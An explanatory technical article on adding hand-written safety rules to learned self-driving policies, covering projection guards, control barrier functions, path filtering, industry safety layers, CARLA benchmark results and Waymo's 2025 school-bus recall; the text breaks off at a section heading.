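For continuous commands, engineers can use *projection*, which replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a *guard* of this type, a module that checks all commands and changes only those that break a rule. They attached it to TransFuser v6, a successor of the Transfuser autopilot described earlier, without retraining the network. In the CARLA simulator, the guard raised the share of unfamiliar routes that the car completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%.

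The policy's command is a pair of numbers, x₀ = (u₀, s₀), where u₀ ranges from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle) and s₀ is the steering. On every pass, the guard processes this pair in three stages, which the researchers call *read*, *reason* and *restrict*.

In the read stage, the guard collects the command and four other outputs that the network and sensors already produce: the objects detected by the cameras and other sensors, an overhead map of the scene, radar measurements, and the policy's planned path. These supply the predicates and measurements.

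In the reason stage, five rules each use the scene to limit one part of the command. Four of them limit u, one each for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth caps steering to keep the sideways force on the tires within bounds. At a given steering angle, that force grows with the square of the speed, so the cap shrinks with the square of the speed, down to a fixed minimum.

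The red-light rule starts from the *safe speed*, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the distance d that remains. It comes from the same braking formula as the stop-or-go rule, solved for speed:

v_safe = √(2ad).

The limit on u is then

g = (v_safe − v) / v_c,

where v is the car's speed and v_c is a scaling speed that sets how sharply the guard reacts. The guard cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1.

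In the restrict stage, the guard looks for the permitted command x* that differs least from the policy's. Formally, it solves a *quadratic program*, which means minimizing a squared quantity under linear limits:

minimize ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to Dx ≤ g(o).

Here g(o) is the list of limits for the current scene o, and the fixed matrix D records which part of the command each limit applies to.

Suppose the light is 50 m away and the car can brake at 4 m/s². The safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 m/s. The car is travelling at 22 m/s and the scaling speed is 5 m/s, so u can be at most (20 − 22)/5 = −0.4. The policy outputs (0.6, 0.1), which is fairly firm throttle and slight steering. The nearest permitted command is (−0.4, 0.1), so the car brakes but keeps the policy's steering.

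The quadratic program in this guard doesn't need a solver, because each rule limits only one of the two numbers and the solution is to cut each number off at its tightest limit. A solver becomes necessary when a rule makes the limit on one number depend on the other. A rule about tire grip would do this, since hard braking leaves less grip for steering. Which action is "nearest" then also depends on how the engineers scale braking against steering.

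All the limits on u are upper limits and none is below −1, so full braking is always a solution. When several rules apply, the strictest limit holds. Since the guard only imposes upper limits, it can only slow the car down. If the policy plans a path into the oncoming lane, the guard can stop the car but can't replace the path with a better one.

The guard's obstacle rule considers only obstacles within a corridor around the path that the policy plans to follow, because a simple check of the area ahead would brake for parked cars on every bend. The guard narrows this corridor when the policy is steering around something. Cameras identify the object, and radar measures its speed. A radar detection alone also counts as evidence of a solid object, so the car can brake for debris that the network can't identify. If a confirmed obstacle briefly disappears from view, the guard doesn't release the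 brakes immediately.

### What projection can guarantee

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the guard's corrections as safe by construction if perception reports the hazard correctly. But the formula sets the limit to zero at exactly the safe speed, so the car may coast when it should already be braking at 4 m/s². It begins to brake only after it has exceeded the safe speed for the remaining distance.

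How much this matters depends on the car. Suppose full braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s² and deceleration is proportional to the command. The −0.4 in the example then gives 3.2 m/s², but stopping from 22 m/s in 50 m takes 4.84 m/s². The limit tightens as the car approaches, but the braking remains too weak to stop it in time. If the policy keeps proposing throttle, the car is still moving at about 6 m/s when it reaches the point where it should have stopped, and it comes to rest nearly 4 m beyond it. The guard measures d with a buffer, which would have to cover those 4 m. A smaller scaling speed would reduce the overshoot but make corrections harsher.

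*Control barrier functions*, the general theory behind projection, deal with this lag directly. Ames and colleagues set it out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017). The engineer chooses a function h that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative elsewhere. For the red light, a natural choice is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop:

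h = d − v²/(2a).

The controller must then choose its command so that h never falls too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The constant γ, which engineers choose, sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. If the condition always holds, h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay and never drops below zero. For the red light, dh/dt = −v − vw/a, where w is the car's acceleration, and the condition becomes

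w ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 50 m, the margin h is zero, and the condition requires braking at the full 4 m/s². The guard's formula gives a limit of zero in the same state. At 18 m/s and the same distance, h is 9.5 m. With γ = 1 per second, the car must already brake at 1.9 m/s², while with γ = 2 it may still accelerate slightly. Raising γ makes the car brake later and harder.

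This condition is linear in the acceleration, so it fits into the same kind of quadratic program. It guarantees that a car that starts with h ≥ 0 never runs out of stopping distance, provided that the model of the car's response is accurate, the measurements of d and v are correct, and the brakes can deliver the braking the condition requires. The guarantee also assumes continuous correction, so a computer that acts every tenth of a second needs a little extra margin, as the monitor in a Simplex design does. Finally, it assumes that the red light is visible in time. If the light turns red when h is already negative, the guarantee does not apply, so the decision at the yellow light has to prevent that situation.

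### Choosing among candidate plans

Some policies produce several candidate paths and score each one. A rule can then change the candidates or their scores before the car chooses a path. In *filtering*, the rule deletes the paths that break a requirement, and the car follows the best-scored path that remains. In *rescoring*, the rule subtracts a penalty from the scores of those paths instead, so one of them can still be chosen if its original score is high enough.

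Suppose a policy at a red light assigns a probability of 0.5 to a path straight through, 0.3 to a path that brakes too weakly to stop before the line, and 0.2 to a path that stops at the line. A filter deletes the first two because they cross the line, so the car follows the third and stops. The stop is smooth because the remaining path came from the policy and brakes as a trained driver would, whereas a limit on the pedals would have produced a cruder stop.

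Filtering guarantees that the chosen path passes the check only if at least one candidate does. Suppose a policy draws its candidates independently at random, and each has a 5% chance of stopping at the line. The chance that none of them stops is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, with 20 draws and 0.6% with 100. A policy with a fixed list of paths, such as VADv2, avoids this problem if the list contains a suitable stop for every speed and distance. Otherwise the system needs a fallback.

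*SafetyNet* (Vitelli and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer of hand-written checks to a learned planner for real cars. The layer tests the planner's path for collisions and physical feasibility. If the path fails, the layer generates simple alternatives along the lane and picks the feasible one closest to the planner's original path.

A path is easier to check than a single command because it shows where the car is meant to be in three seconds, but the check is only as good as the prediction of where other road users will be by then. The car also does not follow a path exactly, so a filter that passes a path ending 10 cm short of the stop line gives little assurance that the car will stop before the line.

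### Giving orders to learned skills

In the designs so far, the rule corrects what the policy proposes. A written program can instead make the high-level decisions and call on learned skills to carry them out. In *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021) trained five separate networks in CARLA, one each for driving straight, turning left, turning right, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. For a right turn at a traffic light, their program calls the straight-driving network until the car reaches the junction. It then holds the car there while the light is red, which they point out doesn't require learning, and calls the right-turn network when the light turns green.

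Around the networks they put a safety wrapper, which resembles a shield although it doesn't solve a game in advance. Before each command, the program goes through a list of five requirements. If the state violates one of them, the program returns a fixed safe command and doesn't consult the network at all. The order of the list matters, since the first violated requirement determines the command. The one for red lights, in temporal logic, is

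□(¬T ∧ ○T → ○(¬T R stop)).

The symbol □ means "always", ○ means "at the next step", and T is the predicate "the light is red". R is a variant of the "release" operator, and requires the condition on its right to hold until the condition on its left becomes true. The formula requires that whenever the light turns red, the car is stopped from then until the light is no longer red.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues then translated the requirements into assertions in the program's code and proved them in 51 seconds with Nagini, a verification tool. The proof shows, for example, that if the program has registered a vehicle dangerously close ahead and is not changing lane, it commands full brake, no throttle and straight steering. It doesn't show that the distance measurement was right or that full braking stops the car in time. A moving car can't stop by the next step, so in practice the requirement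 is to begin braking. The proof also doesn't cover the learned networks, so it doesn't show that the right-turn network turns right.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a similar design that is written entirely by hand, with one control policy for each type of driving situation, such as crossing a junction or merging. They show that a whole journey is safe if each policy is safe in its own situation and the transitions between situations meet certain conditions. The result assumes perfect perception, and the input includes the time until the light turns red, which a camera can't measure. If the policies were learned, engineers would have to find a way to show that each network meets its safety conditions.

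An end-to-end policy isn't divided into separate skills. The program can still send it commands if the policy has an input for them, such as a route instruction or a target speed, and if its training covered the command in question. A network trained only with "left", "right" and "straight" can't follow a command to stop at the line. Adding that command requires more training, which changes the policy.

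### The yellow-light rule in three designs

The yellow-light rule produces a stored decision, STOP or GO, and engineers can attach the rule to a trained policy by switching, by projection or through a rule program. In the earlier example, the car is in the option zone, 60 m from the line at 20 m/s, and the decision is STOP.

With switching, the monitor transfers control from the policy to a simple stopping controller, which brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the car after 56 m, 4 m short of the line. The stopping controller stays in control until the light turns green, so it must also steer, unless the engineers switch only the pedals and leave steering to the policy. Steering is simple on a straight road but harder on a curved approach with a cyclist alongside.

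With projection, the policy still controls the steering and much of the timing. The published guard's light rule covers only red, but engineers could apply the same limit whenever the stored decision is STOP. At 60 m the safe speed is 21.9 m/s, so with the same scaling speed the limit on u is +0.38, and the policy can still hold its speed. The limit reaches zero at 50 m and, closer than that, requires braking. Projection does not interfere if the policy brakes earlier, or brakes harder for a car ahead. If the policy ignores the light, the stop is later and rougher than with the switching design, and a larger buffer is needed.

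A rule program issues the stop command, and a learned skill carries it out. This may produce the smoothest result of the three methods, but it depends on the skill executing the command reliably. Engineers who can't accept that dependence can add a guard after the skill.

| Design | What the policy decides after STOP | What the policy decides after GO | What the design needs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
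| Switching | nothing until green | everything, including whether to brake needlessly | nothing |
| Projection | steering, and braking beyond the required minimum | everything, including whether to brake needlessly | a command to limit |
| Rule program | how to stop | how to cross | an input for orders and training to follow them |

GO is harder to enforce than STOP. The half-braking described earlier can also occur when the rule's output is GO. To prevent this by projection, engineers would have to add a lower limit on u that keeps the policy from braking for the light. But a brake command doesn't indicate why the policy is braking, so the same limit would also keep it from braking for a pedestrian that it had detected and the guard had missed. If the guard's own pedestrian rule also applied, it would conflict with the limit, and no command would satisfy both. Switching to a "go" controller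 has a similar drawback, because that controller would have to detect anything that might be in the intersection.

A rule program can give its command before the policy acts, so a well-trained skill can cross the junction and still brake for the pedestrian. With the other two designs, engineers can enforce STOP and leave GO to the policy, but some hesitant cars will then enter the junction late. The rule's one exception, which allows a switch from GO to STOP, halts those that can still stop.

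### What carmakers and suppliers run

Several companies now describe an engineered safety layer beside or behind a learned driving policy. Most of the descriptions are short, and they come from the companies' own publicity.

The chip maker Nvidia supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. By Nvidia's account, the end-to-end stack does the core driving and the classical one adds guardrails. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* reports the same two stacks in the new S-Class. This sounds like a Simplex design, but Kani doesn't explain which stack prevails when they disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated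 on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts. The name suggests that this component chooses between the stacks.

Mobileye has published the most about its rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical definition of careful driving that does not depend on how the driving system is built. They justify it partly by how much driving they would otherwise need. Showing by driving alone that a car causes less than one fatality in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again.

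RSS sets safe distances from worst-case assumptions. A following car must leave enough room even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the follower accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², moderate braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s². During the response time the follower covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s, and it then needs 57.8 m to stop. The leader stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 43 m. The obstacle rule in the guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues is a variant of this calculation that leaves out the acceleration during the response time, so it would give 35 m for the same figures.

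When the distance is too short, RSS prescribes a "proper response", such as braking until the distance is safe again. Mobileye states that a car which keeps the required distances and responds properly will never cause an accident through its driving decisions. The company addresses perception errors separately, with redundant sensors. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, show RSS as a "doer-checker" arrangement, in which an AI-based planner proposes an action and a checker tests whether it is safe.

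The learned part of Mobileye's system has meanwhile grown. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a "learned driving policy" and "mathematical safety models" as parts of one system. The company trains that policy by self-play, in which many simulated road users learn by driving among one another. At the CES trade show in 2025, Mobileye described a fast process that handles reflexive decisions and includes the safety layer, and a slower one that reasons about the whole scene and doesn't affect safety. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports the same division.

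Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a separate onboard layer to verify the paths produced by its learned driver, a generative model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that such checks are possible because the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in explicit form. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path violates one. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the layer is there because even the best models hallucinate, and a car on the road can't reload and try again.

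Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, though it looks like filtering with written rules. The limits may be explicit but applied by a component that is at least partly learned. If so, the arguments for verifying a simple monitor don't carry over to it unchanged.

General Motors plans something similar. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, proposes guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins that act directly on the planned path, though he names no car that has them. He thinks the simplest approach, putting constraints around an end-to-end model, makes the model safer but leaves it hard to inspect and validate. He would therefore also train the network to output a readable description of the scene, which the guardrails would use.

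## Do added rules reduce misbehavior in tests?

The most direct way to test a graft is to run the same trained policy twice over the same routes, once alone and once with the rule attached. The runs have to be *closed-loop*, meaning the system's actions change what it sees next. When a rule brakes the car, it puts the car in a position the policy alone would not have reached, and a test on recorded driving would miss the consequences. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published a test close to this design in August 2026, using the guard described in the previous section. With the guard, the car had a little over half as many collisions, but it drove more slowly and ran out of time more often. The test does not show whether the guard's red-light rule works.

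### One policy, with and without a guard

The trained policy was TransFuser v6 (TFv6). The routes came from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which measures how much of a policy's skill carries over to scenes it did not meet in training. It has 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, averaging 219 m in length. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but a pedestrian might cross the road on the familiar route and an animal on the unfamiliar one. Other unfamiliar routes have cars parked at odd angles, construction sites without their warning sign, or a wall across the road with a picture of a road printed on it. *Fail2Drive* tested seven learned policies, and their average success rate was 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes.

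Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran each route three times, for a total of 300 runs on each type of route. The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the car completes the route cleanly. The *driving score* is the share of the route that the car covers, reduced by a factor for every infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one.

| Routes | Measure | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
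|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar | driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Unfamiliar | combined score | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| Familiar | success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar | driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Familiar | combined score | 91.7 | 89.4 |

On unfamiliar routes, successful runs rose from 212 to 244. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The paper's headline figure of up to 53% fewer collisions refers to pedestrian collisions, which fell from 19 to 9 in 300 runs.

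Some of the improvement could be luck. If the 300 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference in success rate would be about 3.5 points, and the gain of 10.6 points would be three times that. But the runs are repeats of only 100 routes. If all three runs of a route always ended the same way, the standard error would be 6 points, and the gain would be less than twice that. A route-by-route comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one. The figures for TFv6 alone also come from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than from new runs, so small differences in how the two teams ran the simulator may have affected the results. A real improvement still seems much more likely than not, since all three kinds of collision became rarer.

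### What the guard costs on familiar roads

The guard can only slow the car down, so it replaces some collisions with delay. Even without the guard, TFv6 drove too slowly for the surrounding traffic on 72.3% of routes. With the guard, that share rose to 92.0%, and the share of runs that exceeded the time limit rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

On the familiar routes, the guard had fewer errors to correct, and the combined score fell from 91.7 to 89.4. The success rate there fell by only three runs out of 300, which could easily be chance. The loss was clearer on an older benchmark, *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 220 short CARLA routes with scenarios that TFv6 handles well. There the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, increasing the number of failed routes from about 2 to about 11.

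Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that a safety constraint should act when the policy is about to err and otherwise not intervene. The loss on familiar routes shows that the constraint sometimes intervenes unnecessarily, since one that acted only when the policy was wrong would cause no loss there. The researchers accept this and treat the loss as a measure of how often these unnecessary interventions happen.

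Whether the guard is worth adding depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar hazards. If q is the share of hazards that are unfamiliar, the guard adds 10.6 points of success on that share and, judging by Bench2Drive, subtracts 4.2 points on the rest. It raises overall success if 10.6q > 4.2(1 − q), or q > 28%. With the smaller loss of 1.0 point on the familiar Fail2Drive routes, the threshold is only 9%. This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, but most people would accept several timeouts to avoid hitting one pedestrian.

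The researchers also report that the guard nearly halved the drop in combined score between familiar and unfamiliar routes, from 18.4% to 9.8%. Part of that improvement comes from the guarded car's lower score on the familiar routes. If it had kept the original score of 91.7 there, the drop would have been 12.1%.

### Why the two scores disagree

On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the success rate by 15% in relative terms but the driving score by only 0.6%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score rose so little because it rewards progress along the route, so a car that crashes after travelling a long way can outscore one that waits for a gap that never opens.

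Jia and colleagues give the formula. The score for one run is

100 × c × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where c is the share of the route completed and each p is a factor for one infraction, such as 0.7 for running a red light. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. A car that hits an obstacle, gets past it and finishes the route therefore scores 65. One that stops behind the same obstacle halfway along the route, and waits there until time runs out, scores at most 50. The crash does outscore the stop, so the complaint has a basis.

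The success rate is no better for comparing these two runs, because it counts both as failures. The researchers want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of failure, but neither of their two measures does that, and neither does the average of the two.

The driving score also includes a penalty that the success rate seems to ignore. If every successful run scored 100, the average driving score could not be lower than the success rate, but on the familiar routes it is lower for both versions of the car. The guarded car's successful runs there must have lost at least 6 points each on average, even if every failed run scored zero. The most likely cause is the penalty for driving too slowly. According to the change log on the code page for Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive*, the benchmark's maintainers removed that penalty from the driving score in August 2024 and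 began to report driving efficiency separately. Gerstenecker and colleagues follow Bench2Drive's protocol, but some of their driving scores are below the success rates too, so their version appears to have kept the penalty or something like it.

This accounts for most of the disagreement. Turning a run that hits a fixed object into a clean run adds 35 points to its score. A net gain of 32 such runs out of 300 should raise the average driving score by about 3.7 points, but it rose by only 0.5. Slower driving in the remaining runs and routes that the car no longer finished offset the other 3 points or so.

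That loss reflects a real problem, since a car that crawls or stalls in the road is a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the traffic behind it. Jia and colleagues even make the opposite complaint, that the driving score's heavy penalties for infractions encourage overcautious driving. And caution doesn't have to lower the score by much. A hand-written expert driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues ran on the same unfamiliar routes scored 94.0, although some of those routes require the car to stop and wait for a minute. The delay is still a fault, even though the way the driving score is calculated makes the guard's benefit hard to see.

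### What the results show about red lights

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues always ran the guard's five rules together, and their paper gives no count of red-light violations with or without the guard.

The test routes could hardly have shown a benefit from a red-light rule anyway. None of the 17 kinds of scene in Fail2Drive tests whether a car obeys a real traffic light. One shows a picture of a red light on an advertisement or a bus stop, where the car should keep going, so a red-light rule could only do harm. Bench2Drive does include junctions with signals, but TFv6 failed only about two of its 220 routes without the rule, which left little room for improvement.

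The obstacle rule probably contributed the most to the gain on unfamiliar routes. In two kinds of scene, something blocks the whole road for 60 seconds, and the correct response is to stop until it disappears. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' own tests, the four best policies had a combined score of around 100 on the familiar versions of the wall routes and zero on the unfamiliar ones. They either mistook the road printed on the wall for a real one or tried to steer around the wall. A guard with radar and a brake is well suited to this problem, and the guard's paper shows it stopping for such a wall. Five of the 100 unfamiliar routes appear to use the wall scene. If TFv6 failed all five alone and passed them with the guard, they would account for 5 of the 10.6 points gained.

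A test of the red-light rule needs a policy that often runs red lights. MILE would be suitable because, at the rate Li and colleagues measured on its worst set of routes, it would commit about 17 traffic-light violations in 10 km. Engineers could add only a red-light rule and drive the same 10 km, which would be enough to show the effect of a working rule. They would also need to count needless stops at green lights, since a rule that stopped the car at every light would eliminate violations too.

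### How much depends on perception

The expert driver, an extended version of the rule-based planner PDM-Lite, reads the true position of every object from the simulator. With this perfect information, it had a combined score of 94.6 on the unfamiliar routes, against 80.6 for the guarded TFv6.

Perception may not explain the whole 14-point gap, because the expert also plans its own path and can steer around an obstacle, whereas the guard can only brake. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended the expert specifically to solve these scenes, partly to check that each one had a solution. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how rules would do on scenes that the people writing them had not seen.

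Perfect information was not enough for another system in the same test. PlanT 2.0 also receives true object positions, but its planner is a neural network trained on standard CARLA scenes. Its combined score on the unfamiliar routes was 64.8, below that of TFv6 without a guard. At some construction sites, its score fell from 100 to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning barrier in place. The network had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, so knowing exactly where the barrier stood did not help.

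TransFuser++, an earlier relative of TFv6, failed in both ways. On one blocked road, it detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive at full speed. A written rule would correct that error, because it could use the network's detection of a vehicle on the planned path. On other routes, an obstacle was visible in the data from the car's laser scanner, but the network did not detect it. A rule that relied on the network's list of objects, without the guard's separate use of radar, would not have responded to these obstacles.

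The published results don't include a run that gives the same guard true object positions and changes nothing else. Such a run would separate the two causes. If the success rate rose to the expert's level, perception would be the main limit. If it hardly changed, the limit would be that the guard can only brake.

### Earlier hybrids and rule-based planners

Vitelli and colleagues made an earlier comparison with and without rules using SafetyNet, the system described in the previous section. The team, then at Toyota's Woven Planet unit, trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving. Adding the hand-written checks reduced the planner's collisions in simulation by 95%. The team then drove a real car with the combined system in downtown San Francisco.

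That is about twice the reduction that the guard achieved for pedestrians. SafetyNet can substitute another path instead of only braking, which would help explain the difference. The test conditions also differ, since Vitelli and colleagues tested ordinary city driving, whereas half of the guard's routes contain objects chosen to confuse the network.

Two years later, a planner made almost entirely of rules beat learned planners to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which tested planners in simulations based on recorded traffic from four cities. Dauner and colleagues, who built the winning planner, described it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It generates 15 candidate paths along the lane, using a standard car-following formula with five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It then simulates each candidate a few seconds ahead, scores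 it for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best. The winning entry also contained a neural network, which adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The network improved the entry's predictions of where human drivers would go but had no real effect on how the car drove.

This looked like strong evidence for rules at the time, but it has weakened since. By 2025 a policy called CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, scored 91.3 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, close to the rule-based planner's 93. The test also favored rules. Planners in nuPlan receive a list of objects instead of camera images, and Gerstenecker and colleagues note that its recorded traffic has few rare events. Under those conditions, a planner can do well by following the lane and keeping a sensible distance.

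### A yellow-light rule in Autoware

The stop-or-go rule has also been tested separately, in a system where engineers wrote most of the decision-making by hand. The system was Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many research groups use. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested it on 14 simulated driving tasks in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), including one in which a light turns yellow as the car approaches.

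The car approached at 5 m/s, and the yellow lasted 4 s. The researchers varied how far the car was from the line when the light changed, measured in seconds of travel. In 119 runs, the car stopped 98 times and drove through 21 times. It stopped whenever it was at least 1.93 s from the line and drove through whenever it was 1.64 s away or less. Among human drivers, as described earlier, there is a range of three or four seconds in which some stop and others drive through.

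A formula should produce a sharp threshold. Autoware's documentation describes a traffic-light module that compares the distance the car needs to stop with the distance it can cover during the yellow, as in the 1960 model. The module stops the car in the option zone, and in the dilemma zone it brakes harder than its normal limits allow. The results fit this description. At 5 m/s the car could have reached the line before red from as far as 20 m away, but it stopped in every run that began at 9.7 m or more. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 3 m/s², the stopping formula given earlier yields 9.2 m, or 1.83 s of travel, which lies between the runs where the car passed and those where it stopped. Other combinations of values would fit equally well, so Autoware's actual settings can't be inferred from this match.

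The test was easy, however. A car at 5 m/s with those values has no dilemma zone if the yellow lasts at least 1.83 s, and this yellow lasted more than twice as long. The researchers counted stopping as normal from 0.83 s or more away and passing as normal from up to 4.8 s away, so either decision was acceptable between those limits. The clean threshold shows that the rule is consistent, which is useful, but none of the runs required a hard choice.

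In all 98 stops, the car was right to stop but ended past the stop line, by 0.37 to 1.61 m. Liu and colleagues counted overshoots of up to 1.2 m as normal, because a crosswalk usually begins at least that far beyond the line, but 25 of the stops went farther. To pass the task, the car only had to avoid a collision. Under the rule "do not cross the line on red", every one of these stops could have counted as a violation. The fault was in how the car carried out the decision, perhaps in how the software measures the car's position or controls the brakes.

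The researchers fed the true positions of other road users directly into the software, so perception played no part in these results. Even so, Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 tasks. In one task, a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, and Autoware hit them in 79% of runs. In another, an oncoming vehicle drifted into Autoware's lane. Autoware hit it in 71% of runs and never moved sideways to avoid it. In a simulation of ordinary traffic around a test site in Michigan, Liu and colleagues estimated a crash rate of about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average.

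Several of the failures came from rules that were reasonable in theory. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it did not react to a car that was clearly about to pull in front of it until that car was in its path. In another case, it had a green light but stopped in the middle of the junction for a car on the cross street. That car had a red light, but Autoware's software for predicting other vehicles' movements doesn't account for traffic lights, so it predicted that the car would keep coming.

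The same study also tested a learned system, a Tesla with FSD version 12.5.5, on the real test track. The researchers sent a dummy car across its path in five cases and a dummy child in another five, and the Tesla avoided all ten. Autoware collided in 56% and 79% of its runs on the corresponding tasks. Ten cases are very few, and the cars approached at different speeds, the Tesla on a track and Autoware in simulation. But the results fit the case for grafts, because the written rule did well at the traffic light, where speed and distance determine the right action, and written code did badly where the car had to respond to what someone else was doing.

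### Rules for a robot's workspace

Outside driving, *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines written rules with learned perception to judge whether a robot's situation is safe. The rules, such as "it is unsafe to hold a sharp object close to a person", come from human experts, and a trained network supplies the predicates. *Neuro-symbolic* systems join neural networks to explicit rules.

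An existing vision model first finds the objects in a photograph. A small network then gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "the robot is holding scissors" and 0.8 for "the scissors are close to a person". The rule multiplies these values, giving 0.72 for "unsafe". Because multiplication is smooth, training can work backward through the rule. People label only whether a scene satisfies a rule, and training adjusts the predicates until the rule gives the right answers. This matters for added rules in general, because labeling every predicate in every image by hand is expensive.

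With all the rules in use, the system correctly judged 92% of scenes in photographs of real robots in seven kinds of situation. Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 55%, and adding the rules to its prompt did not change that average. On a narrower test, whether a hard object held above a laptop is unsafe, adding the rules to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from zero to 36%. The system with explicit rules got every case in that test right.

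The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the vision-language model had no training on these photographs and much larger models exist. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary neural classifier that Ye and colleagues trained separately for each of the seven situations. The system with rules still did better, averaging 98% accuracy against the classifier's 91%. The explicit rules are also practical because one set of predicates serves several tasks.

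In these tests, the system judged still photographs. Nobody has yet connected its output to a robot arm to see whether it reduces accidents. The rule also can't work when the vision model fails to find the scissors.

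## What goes wrong where the rule meets the learned policy?

A rule and a learned policy can each work as designed but together produce a fault. Engineers can miss such an *interface conflict* if they test each part alone. It can also appear long after they wrote the rule, when an update changes a component that the rule depends on. Something similar happened in 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past stopped school buses.

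### Waymo and the school buses

A US school bus that is loading or unloading children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed as required, then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its December 2025 recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

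Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and made it drive on.

The features had existed before without causing this behavior, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the new predictions led it to treat waiting cars as being in the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behavior, the last on 14 November,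 and of no collisions.

The fix made staying put for a school bus with active signals take priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It does not state in the report whether it also corrected the predictions. If it didn't, the software may still sometimes identify the car as blocking the bus, but the car should no longer move in response.

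Waymo also does not say which of these parts its engineers wrote by hand and which it trained. The conflict may well have been between a rule and a learned component, since predictions of what other road users will do usually come from a trained network, and a priority between two considerations is easy to write as a rule. It could also have been between two learned components. Either way, a feature that had not caused this problem before began to fail because its input had changed.

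### Violations after the fix

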